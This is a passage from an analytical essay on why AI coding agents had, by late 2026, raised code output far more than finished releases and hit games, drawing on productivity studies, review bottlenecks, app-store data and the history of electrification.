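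These results bear only indirectly on coding, because most of the tasks called for judgment, and in October the models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. The FrontierCode benchmark tests code directly. Cognition, the company behind it, sells a coding agent called Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that models have already shown they can write correct code, and that the test should be whether a project's maintainer would merge it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent works alone on a real, difficult issue from an open-source project. Graders run tests the agent has not seen, then check the change against a maintainer's written requirements, such as that it breaks nothing else and follows the project's conventions.

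Cognition launched version 2.0 of the benchmark in October 2026, and the next month Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in Anthropic's own comparison. So the strongest public model still falls well short of what maintainers want on hard problems. However, the benchmark leaves out the developer who would normally correct the agent. A change that a maintainer would reject may need only twenty more minutes of work, in which case the agent has still saved most of a day.

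Unnoticed mistakes are worse for the person relying on the agent. The Next Web argues that AI-written code ships faster but the bugs arrive later, and the net effect could be negative. METR's trials would miss much of this harm, because METR stops timing when the developer finishes the task. The argument is plausible, but doubling the number of pull requests need not produce more bad code. He and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers whose firm had ordered them to double their output, and found no rise in the share of changes later undone.

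### Signs of larger gains in 2026

The best reply to the sceptics is that much of their evidence is old. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows these models closely, dates a turning point to around November 2025, when GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 could solve many much harder coding problems. METR's first trial ended in June 2025 and its second began that August, so neither is a fair test of the agents people used in 2026.

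AI has also quickly become better at producing finished work. On the Remote Labor Index, human judges compare AI's work with a paid professional's on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index came out, and on 15.8% by the summer of 2026. Fable 5 achieved the latter score, about twice that of Opus 4.8. AI still failed on most projects, but handing over even about one project in six is a real saving for a client.

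Release counts also rose, as Judge's argument implied they should if the gains were real. The surge in low-effort software came about a year after he looked for it.

### Professionals and beginners

The sceptical view explains 2025 well. In the first half of that year, AI made experienced developers slower on code they knew, and many others had barely started to use it, so Judge's flat charts are about what one would expect. The view is much worse at explaining 2026, when new apps doubled and Steam broke its monthly records.

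Both can be true because the trials tested professionals, while beginners made much of the new software. Someone who cannot program has no existing coding speed for AI to increase. Without AI, the trainer who made *FireField* would probably have made no game at all, and a trial of experienced developers could not measure that kind of gain.

Most headline outputs come from professional teams, however, and the sceptics are right that the gains for these teams are smaller than claimed. Counts of code that are 8 or 45 times higher don't show how much more the teams can finish. METR's results, adjusted for the missing tasks, and the OpenAI researchers' answers about headcount both fit a typical gain of between 1.2 and 2 times in early 2026. The gain was probably larger for the keenest users, and it may have grown for everyone since. Smaller gains explain much of the shortfall in headline outputs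 but not all of it, because even a gain of 1.5 times, if it carried through to finished products, would give players 50% more good games each year.

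## The view that human work after coding sets the pace

Faster coding speeds up a whole project by the same factor only if the rest of the work speeds up too. Suppose coding takes three months of a ten-month project, and people spend the other seven on design, review, testing and launch. An agent that made coding 1.5 times as fast, a plausible figure for professionals in early 2026, would save one month, and even instantaneous coding would save only three.

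People who hold this view can accept that agents are very good at coding, but they think few famous products have appeared because coding was rarely the slowest part of making one. Demirer and colleagues cite a formula from the economist Charles Jones for how much output can grow. If AI fully takes over tasks that account for a share *s* of spending, output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*). When the share is 30%, the limit is 1.43, however good the AI becomes.

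### Coding's share of software and game work

Coding's share of the work differs widely between projects. The independent game developer whom Wen interviewed used to spend 80% of their time working out how to build features. If AI took over all of that work, the developer could make games up to five times as fast. Large studios employ many people who don't program, so programming must be a much smaller share of their costs, though few studios publish budgets detailed enough to show how small. If programming were 20% of a studio's budget, eliminating that cost would let the studio make five games for the price of four.

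Faster coding might not help a game studio release its games sooner. Programmers and artists on a large game work at the same time, so if the art takes three years and the programming takes two, faster programming does not change the release date. But if the artists are waiting for the programmers to finish a level editor, faster coding could save more time than one would expect from programming's share of the budget.

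A similar limit applies to a single change to a program. *Beyond Code Generation* (Bhati, 2026) reports that a developer at Google spends about an hour of active work on an average change between sending it for review and submitting the final version. If an agent cuts the time needed to write the change from three hours to half an hour, the developer's total falls from four hours to one and a half. Coding becomes six times as fast, but the developer finishes changes less than three times as fast, and the reviewer saves no time.

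### A study of more than 100,000 developers

The best evidence on how much of a coding gain reaches finished software comes from a May 2026 study by Demirer and colleagues. They followed more than 100,000 developers through public GitHub records and Microsoft's internal data on who uses GitHub's AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had been similarly active at the same time of year, one year earlier. Then they compared how much each person's output changed over the following 30 weeks.

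The comparison group comes from an earlier year because many programmers use AI without leaving any public trace. A group from the same year would have included some of these hidden users, which would have made the tools look less useful than they are.

The comparison could also overstate how useful the tools are, because people often try a new tool just as they start a busy period. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on two products that contain no AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program with everything it needs to run). Adopters of each had a burst of activity that soon faded. GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker users settled at about 23% more, compared with 109% more for users of supervised agents. Docker may itself make developers more productive, so the bias is probably smaller than 23%.

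The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Unattended agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured |

Developers with a supervised agent produced more than eight times as much code as before, but only a fifth more releases. This shrinking of a gain between early and later stages of production is called *attenuation*. Verbose code probably accounts for some of the drop at the top of the table. But verbosity cannot explain why commits doubled while releases rose far less, or why autocomplete, where developers accept or reject each suggestion, shows a similar pattern.

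When Demirer and colleagues add up the effects of all three kinds of tool, commits rise by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. The 30% combines only the effects of autocomplete and supervised agents, so it is not quite comparable with the 180%, though people often quote the two together. Unattended agents cannot put out a release themselves, and the researchers could not separate the agents' contribution to their users' releases, so the 30% may leave out some of the help these agents gave.

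The results also differ by tool. Releases rose by 29% among adopters of Claude Code, but by about 1% for GitHub's supervised agent and by almost nothing for Codex. The estimates for GitHub's agent and Codex are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain. Claude Code may be the better tool, or it may have attracted better programmers, and the study's data are not enough to determine which.

The data probably exaggerate the drop from 109% to 20%, because the release figures cover only developers who had put out a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool, about one in six of those who took up Claude Code. These developers are likely to be busier than average, and busy developers gain less from agents. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. Part of the drop may therefore come from counting different people,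 but even the 62% rise in commits among the most active developers is about three times the rise in releases.

Releases also vary in how much software they contain. If the developers of the houseplant app publish an update every fortnight, they might use agents to put three new features in each update instead of one, and the number of releases would stay the same. This matters less for a new game or app, which isn't counted until it comes out.

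### How a gain shrinks from stage to stage

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues built a model in which each stage combines two inputs: the output of the stage before, and human effort. A pull request, for example, needs commits and somebody to put them together. They assume the human effort stays the same, and ask what happens when AI multiplies the output of the earlier stage by a factor *A*. The next stage's output then grows by the factor

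[0.75 × *A*^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

The 0.75 means that 1% more input from the stage before gives about 0.75% more output. The exponents come from the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input replaces another. Bicycle frames and wheels have an elasticity of zero, because extra frames are useless without extra wheels. When the elasticity is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. Demirer and colleagues estimate the elasticity at 0.25, so extra code helps only a little unless people also put more work into the later stages.

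If the amount of code doubles, *A* is 2 and the formula gives 1.43, so the next stage's output rises by 43%. Ten times as much code raises it by 59%, and so does an unlimited amount, because the term containing *A* is already close to zero. Using 1.59 as the new *A* gives 1.32 for the stage after that. The table shows the effect of unlimited code on each of the five remaining stages, alongside the measured effects of supervised agents.

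| Stage | Model, with unlimited code | Measured, supervised agents |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 59% | 187% |
| Commits | 32% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 20% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 9.5% | 20% |

In the model, even unlimited free code raises releases by less than 10%, because people in the later stages work at the same pace as before. Economists call such stages *weak links* because they limit total output however fast the other stages become.

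Demirer and colleagues simplified their model by assuming that its two main numbers are the same at every stage, and they chose those numbers to fit the results for autocomplete. For autocomplete, the model predicts increases of 54%, 30%, 19%, 13% and 9%, against measured increases of 51%, 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. That is a fairly good match, but a model with two adjustable numbers should come reasonably close to five results that mostly decline.

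The assumption that human effort stays fixed probably makes the limit look too strict. A developer who saves three hours of coding can spend them on review and testing, and in the ten-month project example, the whole saving comes from freed time. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that developers would shift their effort this way, but they left this out because it would make the model too hard to solve neatly. The 9.5% is therefore a prediction for a team that gets unlimited code but doesn't change how it works.

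The measured effects of supervised agents are well above the model's limit at every stage. If the model is roughly right, these agents must do more than write code, which is plausible because they can also help with review.

### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Once AI speeds up coding, review is likely to be the next stage that holds up a software team. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026 at a medium-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The company put no limit on what they could spend on AI coding tools.

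The company hit its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 44 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21 a month in early 2025. The median pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain.

It is less certain how much of the doubling came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. On this measure, AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive. The rest of the increase occurred across the whole company at once, and might have come from better models, automated reviewers or pressure to meet the target. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, but by a statistically uncertain 12% in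 older ones. This fits METR's first trial, which found a slowdown on large, mature projects.

The company's pull requests roughly tripled, partly because more people were contributing, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became more cursory. People left written comments on 39% of pull requests before the change and 21% after it.

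These percentages imply that about nine times as many pull requests as before had no human review. The number with a written comment from a person rose by only about two-thirds, not much more than the number of reviewers did. The company therefore doubled its output mostly by letting software check more of the code, rather than by having people review carefully at twice the speed.

When people did review AI-written pull requests, the requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than others of the same size by the same author. They drew more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision.

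The company doubled its output without an obvious fall in quality, which is evidence against a strict version of this view. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to fix bugs than to add features. If every change had needed careful human review, dropping so much of it should have caused visible problems. But these measures are crude, because developers usually discover that code is hard to maintain only when they need to change it, which might be years later.

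The study also follows code only until the company merges it, so it cannot show whether customers got twice as much useful software. The company is not typical either. It had unlimited budgets, plenty of new projects and managers who were keen on AI, and He and colleagues think its gain is closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

Public AI projects on GitHub have changed less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 2,135 such projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it seems to come from a few very prolific people. Among "fleet operators", who show the strongest signs of automation, the review rate was already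 only about 50% before coding agents arrived, and it then fell below 30%.

### Delivery data from other companies

Evidence from a wider range of companies is mixed. DORA, a research group at Google, surveys software professionals every year about how quickly their teams deliver changes and how often those changes cause problems. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (Farrag, 2026) reports that in the 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in release stability. TechTarget's *Google DORA* reports that the 2025 survey no longer found AI slowing delivery. Teams that used more AI delivered more, but their releases were still less stable.

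The 2025 result is some evidence that companies can clear the later stages within a year. But it relies on self-reports, which METR's first trial showed can be far from accurate. The survey for Google's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) also ran from 13 June to 21 July 2025, before most developers had switched to agents.

Delivery looks worse in data from software logs. Farrag cites records from more than 10,000 developers in which merged pull requests rose by 98% and review time by 91%, while the organisations' overall delivery stayed flat. More recent figures come from CircleCI, which runs automated builds and tests for software teams. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem*, published in its newsletter Confident Commit (2026), draws on more than 22 million of these runs from August 2026. Developers usually work on a change in a feature branch, a separate copy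 of the code, and merge it into the main version when it is ready. Since the first quarter, daily activity had risen by 40% on feature branches but only 17% on the main version.

If activity is a fair guide to output, less than half of the growth in new work was reaching the main version. The rest was piling up as unfinished changes or had been abandoned. CircleCI sells tools for testing and merging code, so it has an interest in this diagnosis. But it also reports improvements that do less to help it sell those tools. Builds of the main version were failing less often than at the start of the year, and teams were repairing them sooner.

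Some companies have responded by strengthening the later stages. After Spotify's developers more than doubled the number of changes they merged each month, the company reworked its testing, its monitoring and its ability to undo faulty releases, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Elsewhere, the extra checking seems to fall on senior staff, whose judgment is in short supply. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) describes a survey by the software company Atlassian in which engineering leaders said they spent more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

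### Queues at the App Store

A finished app still has to pass the store's review. Apple has normally taken one or two days to approve an app, but in March 2026 some developers waited between a week and a month or more, according to The Next Web's *Vibe coding is flooding Apple’s App Store, and Apple is fighting back*. In October, several small and medium-sized game studios told Mobilegamer.biz that they were waiting weeks for approval. One studio had five apps that had been in Apple's queue for over a week, although Google had approved all five within 24 hours.

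Apple's own figures look much better. In the spring, it said it was handling more than 200,000 submissions a week in an average of 1.5 days, according to dev.ua. By October, it was handling 378,000 a week in the same average time. Apple had prioritized updates to existing apps and automated more of the process.

Both accounts can be true, because most submissions are not new apps. About 25,000 new apps a week appeared in the second quarter, roughly one-fifteenth of the weekly submissions Apple was handling by October. If every new app waited two weeks and everything else took 15 hours, the average wait would still be only about 1.5 days. A studio with a new game could therefore wait much longer than Apple's average.

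These queues show that human checking can suddenly become a bottleneck. Steam's reviewers had the same problem that autumn, when Valve cancelled its February showcase of demos. But the queues explain very little about the shortage of hit games, because a month's wait matters much less to a studio that has worked on a game for three years than to someone who built an app in a weekend. Google avoided similar delays, which suggests that the queue depends partly on how a store organises its reviews.

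### Whether AI can do the later work as well

The main objection to this view is that AI can speed up the later stages too. If agents can write code, they can also review it, test it and prepare a release, so the human work that sets the pace today may take far less time in a year or two.

There is already good evidence that tools are taking over work after coding. Demirer and colleagues found that autocomplete's effect shrank to 11% by the pull request stage. But unattended agents, which can open pull requests themselves, raised the number of pull requests by 72%, twice their effect on commits. The company that He and colleagues studied was using software to review most of its code within months of setting its target. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code written and software released to narrow as tools take over more stages.

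In their model, AI raises releases more when it helps at a later stage. An agent that doubled the number of pull requests would raise releases by 25%, compared with 9.5% for unlimited code. If AI doubled the amount of code and also made people twice as productive at every later stage, releases would double. Without the help at the last stage, they would rise by only 43%.

Software that checks other software also has limits. Bhati points out that if one model writes a change and another approves it, it is unclear what independent evidence remains that the change is sound. Two similar models may well miss the same mistake. Dividing the work among several agents does not necessarily help either. Bhati describes an experiment with more than 600 coding tasks, in which pairs of cooperating agents succeeded about 30% less often than a single agent that did both parts. The paired agents communicated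 badly and misjudged what their partners were doing.

Automated checking works better when there is an objective test. For example, Meta built a system that uses AI to write tests for its programs. Only 57% of the generated tests passed reliably, and only 25% covered code that existing tests had missed. The system discarded the tests that failed its checks, and Meta's engineers accepted 73% of those it recommended. Good filters like this can make an unreliable generator useful, and they should allow AI to take over much of the technical work between a commit and a release.

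Managers can also move people to the slow stages. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Eastwood reports Demirer's advice that companies shrink their coding teams and put more people on merging, releasing and maintaining products. That should work quite well in software, where a good programmer can usually review code too. It would help much less at a game studio that is short of animators.

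For games and consumer products, the hardest stage to automate may be deciding whether the product is any good. The developer of *Slotbound* still had to test and balance the game by hand, even though AI did most of the programming. A drug company faces a stricter limit because it must wait for clinical trial results.

Human work after coding probably explains a good part of the shortage of hit games, but less of any shortage of ordinary software. Review slowed many teams down in 2025 and 2026, but the company that He and colleagues studied found a way around it in ten months. A studio cannot get around playtesting so easily, because a game released without enough of it will probably join the thousands of new releases on Steam that hardly anyone buys.

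## The view that large results need more time

Coding agents were less than two years old in December 2026, and large games usually take longer than that to make. Even a studio that had solved its review and testing problems could hardly have planned and released one with agents by then. People who hold this view expect the headline products to come later.

People who hold this view point to two delays. One is production time, which is how long a project takes once somebody starts it. The other is the *diffusion lag*, which is how long people and organisations take to adapt to a working technology before its effects appear widely. Production times are easier to check, because they give dates by which certain products should exist.

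### When the agents became good enough

Anthropic released its preview of Claude Code in February 2025, but many programmers think coding agents only became good at the end of that year. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote in a post quoted by Willison (2026) that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". That is a bit strong, since some developers were already using them for real work that summer. Still, a studio planning a three-year project in early 2025 would have taken a large risk by relying on them.

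Agents for work other than coding came later. Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted in January 2025 that agents might "join the workforce" that year and noticeably change what companies produced. Newport, in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, replies that nothing like Claude Code appeared for work outside programming. In one of his examples, ChatGPT Agent spent 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. The wait for results from the parts of a game or business that aren't code may therefore have started later than December 2025.

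### How long games take to make

Ejaw's *How Long Does It Take to Make a Game?*, a guide from a game development company, gives rough production times for games of different sizes. The table adds those times to the two possible starting dates.

| Size of game | Production time | Release if planned in February 2025 | Release if planned in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small, one or two people | 1 month to 1 year | March 2025 to February 2026 | January to December 2026 |
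| Mid-sized, small team | 6 months to 2 years | August 2025 to February 2027 | June 2026 to December 2027 |
| Large, major studio | 2 to 5 years | February 2027 to February 2030 | December 2027 to December 2030 |
| The very largest | 5 to 10 years | February 2030 to February 2035 | December 2030 to December 2035 |

On these figures, no large game planned around coding agents was due by December 2026. Even the quickest to develop, if started the month Claude Code appeared, would have come out in February 2027.

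Two years is also optimistic for a large game. *CMA Discovers Video Game Budgets Are Ballooning* (Parreno, 2023) describes how the UK's competition regulator quoted an August 2021 industry report about big-budget games that studios were then approving for release in 2024 or 2025. Those dates imply about three to four years from approval to release. Invogames' *How Long Does it Take to Make a Video Game?* (2024) puts the average at four to five years even for a game on a single platform, though this is another company's marketing page and the basis for the figure is unclear.

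Agents could shorten these times, but probably not by enough for large results to have appeared already. Suppose a game takes three years, the rest of the team spends 30% of that time waiting for programmers, and agents make the programmers twice as fast. The studio would save a little over five months. If it started in December 2025, it would finish in July 2028 instead of December 2028.

Studios may also use the time saved to make bigger games. Spritecell's *How Long Video Games Take To Make* found that development times rose fairly steadily over the years, and more sharply from 2014. Mobile games seem to have tripled their development time in 12 years. Programmers' tools improved a great deal over the same period, so better tools don't guarantee shorter projects. Budgets grew too. According to the report that the UK regulator quoted, studios were approving $200 million or more for big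 games, up from a typical $50–150 million five years earlier. If agents have a similar effect, large games will arrive no sooner but have more in them, and outsiders will struggle to tell how much of the extra is due to AI.

The big releases of 2026 therefore reveal little about what agents can do. IO Interactive announced its James Bond game, *007 First Light*, in November 2020, more than four years before Claude Code existed. Bain expected *Grand Theft Auto VI* in 2026 (*Squeezed in the Middle*, 2025). Rockstar had announced that game by the time Invogames wrote about it in February 2024, and players had already waited a decade. Agents may have helped finish games like these by fixing bugs or building tools for the artists, but the studios had chosen the design, the technology and the size of the team years earlier.

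Production time would not explain a shortage of small hits, because a very small game planned in December 2025 should be out by now. *Slotbound*, which its developer began around the time the agents improved, fits the table almost exactly. Thousands of other small games had just as much time.

### Why factories gained so late from electricity

The argument that new technologies take a long time to spread comes mainly from the economic historian Paul David. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David explained this by comparing the computer with the dynamo, an electric generator. Electricity had also disappointed for decades before it transformed manufacturing. The light bulb was invented in 1879, but *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* reports that at the turn of the twentieth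 century only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned heavy overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Owners had to arrange the machines around the shafts, in buildings strong enough to support the shafts' weight. When they first bought electric motors, many kept this layout and used each motor to turn a shorter shaft for a group of machines. This method, known as group drive, saved some energy but left the factory much as it was.

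The large gains came from unit drive, in which every machine has its own motor. According to David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, firms that no longer needed the shafts could put up lighter, single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order in which they worked on the product. Materials then moved through the plant faster, and a firm could alter one department without shutting down the rest. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, considers the energy savings less important than the extra output that firms got from the same workers and equipment.

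Most owners waited because replacing a factory that still worked just to use electricity better did not pay. Power also became much cheaper after about 1914, as large regional stations replaced generators in individual plants. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Over the same decade, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by more than 5% a year, after about three decades of growth at less than 1% a year. This growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

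A software company that gives its programmers agents but keeps the same reviewers, meetings and release dates is like a factory at the group-drive stage, which had new electric motors but kept the old shafts.

There are two reasons to expect a shorter lag this time. First, a software team can change its review rules in a week, while a factory building can last for decades. The company that He and colleagues studied reorganised its code review within ten months. Second, the forty-year lag is not a fixed feature of new technologies. David and Wright give as much weight to rising wages as to electricity. Wages were 50–70% higher relative to prices after 1920 than a decade before, largely because mass immigration from Europe had ended, and expensive labour gave firms a strong reason to reorganise. If wages had stayed low, the gains from electricity might have come even later.

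### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising also takes work that official statistics mostly miss. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, is based on this idea. A company that adopts a major new technology spends time training people, redesigning jobs and rebuilding its systems. This work is an investment, like buying a machine, but national accounts record its cost and leave out much of what the company gets for it.

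Suppose a company with 100 employees produces 100 units a year. It assigns ten of them to rebuild its testing and retrain everyone to work with AI agents, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls by 10%, even though the ten were doing valuable work. The next year they return to their usual jobs, the new methods work, and the company produces 120 units. Measured productivity rises by a third from the previous year, but it is only 20% above where it started. On a chart, the fall and the larger rise form a J shape.

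Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the idea to computer hardware and software in the United States. After they counted the hidden investment, their estimate of productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure.

The J-curve explains weak statistics better than it explains missing products, because people would notice a hit game even if national accounts mismeasured it. But investment can also delay products. The employees in the example did stop producing ten units, and a studio may release its next game later if its best engineers are busy setting up agents. Spotify's rebuilt testing and monitoring are this kind of investment.

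### AI as normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for a long lag in AI's effects in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI should spread and take effect as other powerful technologies have, with large economic effects arriving over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the term does not imply that AI's effects will be minor.

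*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, separates the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. It divides adoption into individuals learning to use a product and organisations or laws changing to suit it. Each stage has its own limits on speed. A better model can be ready in months, but air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks. On this view, AI's effects would be slow even if AI kept improving quickly, so the rapid progress of 2026 does not refute it.

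Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the stages with software. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is the product, and individuals creating simple apps are an example of early adoption. That example describes the App Store in 2026 well. On this scheme, the flood of beginners' apps is a sign that the technology has reached the third of four stages, and the largest effects should come in the fourth.

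Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved away from treating the effects of coding agents as simply delayed. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), they compare software work to a sandwich, with writing the code in the middle. Before it, people decide what to build, and after it, people check the result and take responsibility for it. They think AI has already compressed the middle, and that better models alone will not compress the other two layers. They expect even instant, perfect coding to change little from here.

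If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, waiting will not help much. Factory owners eventually removed their shafts and got the full benefit of electricity, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep deciding and checking indefinitely, partly because society can insist on it. This supports the view that human work sets the pace more than the view that large results are coming. They still expect far more software in the long run, because it will be cheaper to make.

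They also bet that people without engineering skills will not make much of the world's software, noting that people had the same hope for FORTRAN, COBOL and SQL. The surge in beginners' apps and games is some evidence against this, but downloads have grown only weakly, which suggests that most of the new apps are not replacing professional products.

In *What will be left for us to work on?* (July 2026), Narayanan adds that he thinks the framework holds unless there is a sharp break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves, a possibility he takes seriously. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* raises a different objection, that gradual effects would not show AI to be like earlier technologies. This is fair, but it matters little for the timing of games and platforms, which depends on how gradual the effects are, not on the kind of technology causing them.

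### Whether AI is spreading too fast for the comparison

Many people reject the comparison with electricity because AI has spread much faster. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports survey results showing that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out. Overall adoption was faster than that of the personal computer or the internet, measured from each technology's first mass-market product. AI users also did not have to wait for power stations to be built, and a new model reaches hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release.

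Narayanan and Kapoor reply that having access to AI does not mean using it, and that light use does not mean work has been reorganised. In the same surveys, only 10% of workers used generative AI every workday. Narayanan's slides estimate that it is used for 0.5–3.5% of work hours, which would raise labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points if AI saves a quarter of the time. The guide adds that almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, still argued in November 2026 that people were adopting AI in the most ordinary way imaginable.

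The reply works well for the whole economy but less well for software. Many programmers rely on agents so heavily that they would not accept METR's condition of doing half their work without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call adoption in software engineering exceptionally rapid and note that the field has few regulatory barriers. A ten-person app company with no old systems shouldn't need decades to reorganise, though a slow-moving hospital or government office may well.

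The early web is a more useful comparison for consumer platforms than the dynamo. Netscape released its first browser in December 1994, and Amazon and eBay both opened within the next nine months. Kling ran a commercial website from 1994 to 1999, and in *Is AI Progress Stalling?* he recalls sites gaining new abilities every few months as large numbers of people learned to build them. He sees no similar group of developers between the AI companies and their users today, and worries that AI is falling behind the web's pace. He admits that his age may affect his impression, and the App Store figures show that many people are building apps. But the web also shows that platforms can start within a year of the technology they depend on and then take a few years to become famous, so an equivalent of eBay that few people have heard of might already exist.

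### Why US productivity growth cannot settle it

In November 2026, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is close to the average since 1947 and at the low end of the range for the previous two years. Sceptics could see this as proof that AI has had no effect, and people who believe in a lag as the flat part of the J-curve.

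Coding agents would be barely noticeable in productivity growth even if they worked very well. Suppose programmers earn 3% of all pay, and agents made them 1.5 times as productive over two years. If all of that gain became useful software, it would add about 0.75 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Demirer and colleagues found that with supervised agents, releases rose roughly a fifth as much as commits. If only a fifth of the gain became useful software, it would add 0.15 points a year, which is less than ordinary swings in the economy.

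Even a clear rise in productivity would be hard to interpret. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish technologies that raise productivity once and then stop adding to its growth, like the light bulb, from those with longer-lasting effects, like the dynamo. The two could look the same in the first few years. A national average also would not show whether any particular product, such as a good game, had been made.

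### Dates that would count against the view

Supporters of this view should say when they would give it up, because otherwise they could explain any failure by saying that more time is needed. According to a comment on *Is AI as Normal Technology a Misnomer?*, Narayanan has said he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026. That is a real commitment, but it concerns AI's capabilities and doesn't set a date by which products should appear.

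Production times indicate when this view can be tested, at least for games. Mid-sized games that small teams planned in December 2025 should nearly all be out by the end of 2027. If they are no better, more numerous or cheaper to make than before, production time will no longer explain much of the lack of gains at studios of that size. The first large games planned around good agents should appear by the end of 2028, and five-year projects by the end of 2030. If major studios still need as much time and as many people in 2030 to get the same results, production time will no longer be a good explanation for them either. The test for new drugs will come later because they take even longer to develop.

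The diffusion lag is harder to test, since a forty-year lag from 2025 would last until 2065. But electricity paid off first where firms built new factories, and a company founded in 2026 similarly has no old routines to replace. It can organise its hiring, review and releases around agents from the start. If slow reorganisation is holding established companies back, these new companies should be pulling clearly ahead by about the end of 2028, with better products from fewer people. If they do no better than companies that merely added agents to their old routines, slow reorganisation was probably not the main problem.

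## The view that audiences are scarcer than software

A studio can finish a good game that few people have time to play. Faster coding gives developers more to sell without giving their customers more time or money. If people already spend about as much on games and apps as they want to, a new product has to take most of its users from an old one.

Suppose a million people each play games for 300 hours a year, and a game needs 3 million hours of play to count as a hit. Then at most 100 games can be hits that year, whether developers release 1,000 or 100,000. The limit would rise if people gave up some television for games, but they have little reason to do so unless the games get better.

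Players' attention can run out even sooner than their time. They choose only among games they have heard of, and a store's front page has the same amount of space even if ten times as many games come out.

### How much people use new apps

The best evidence for this view comes from the second half of the study by Demirer and colleagues, which tracks how much apps are used after release. For each month's new apps, they totaled use over the first three months, measured by downloads on Google Play and on the Chrome Web Store, which offers browser extensions. For Apple's App Store, they counted ratings because they had no download figures.

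More new apps appeared on all three stores, but their total use did not rise on any of them. Ratings on the App Store and downloads on Google Play were roughly the same in 2025 as in 2024. Downloads of new Chrome extensions fell quickly, as they had before agents arrived.

A growing share of new apps also had almost no users. On the App Store, the share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. On Google Play, the share of apps with fewer than 100 downloads rose by less.

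These results count against both a wave of new blockbusters and a large "long tail" of niche apps, because either would have raised total use. A thousand apps with 500 users each would add as much use as one app with half a million. Demirer and colleagues also rule out the possibility that people switched to new apps that suited them better without using more apps overall, arguing that more of the new apps would then have reached at least a modest audience.

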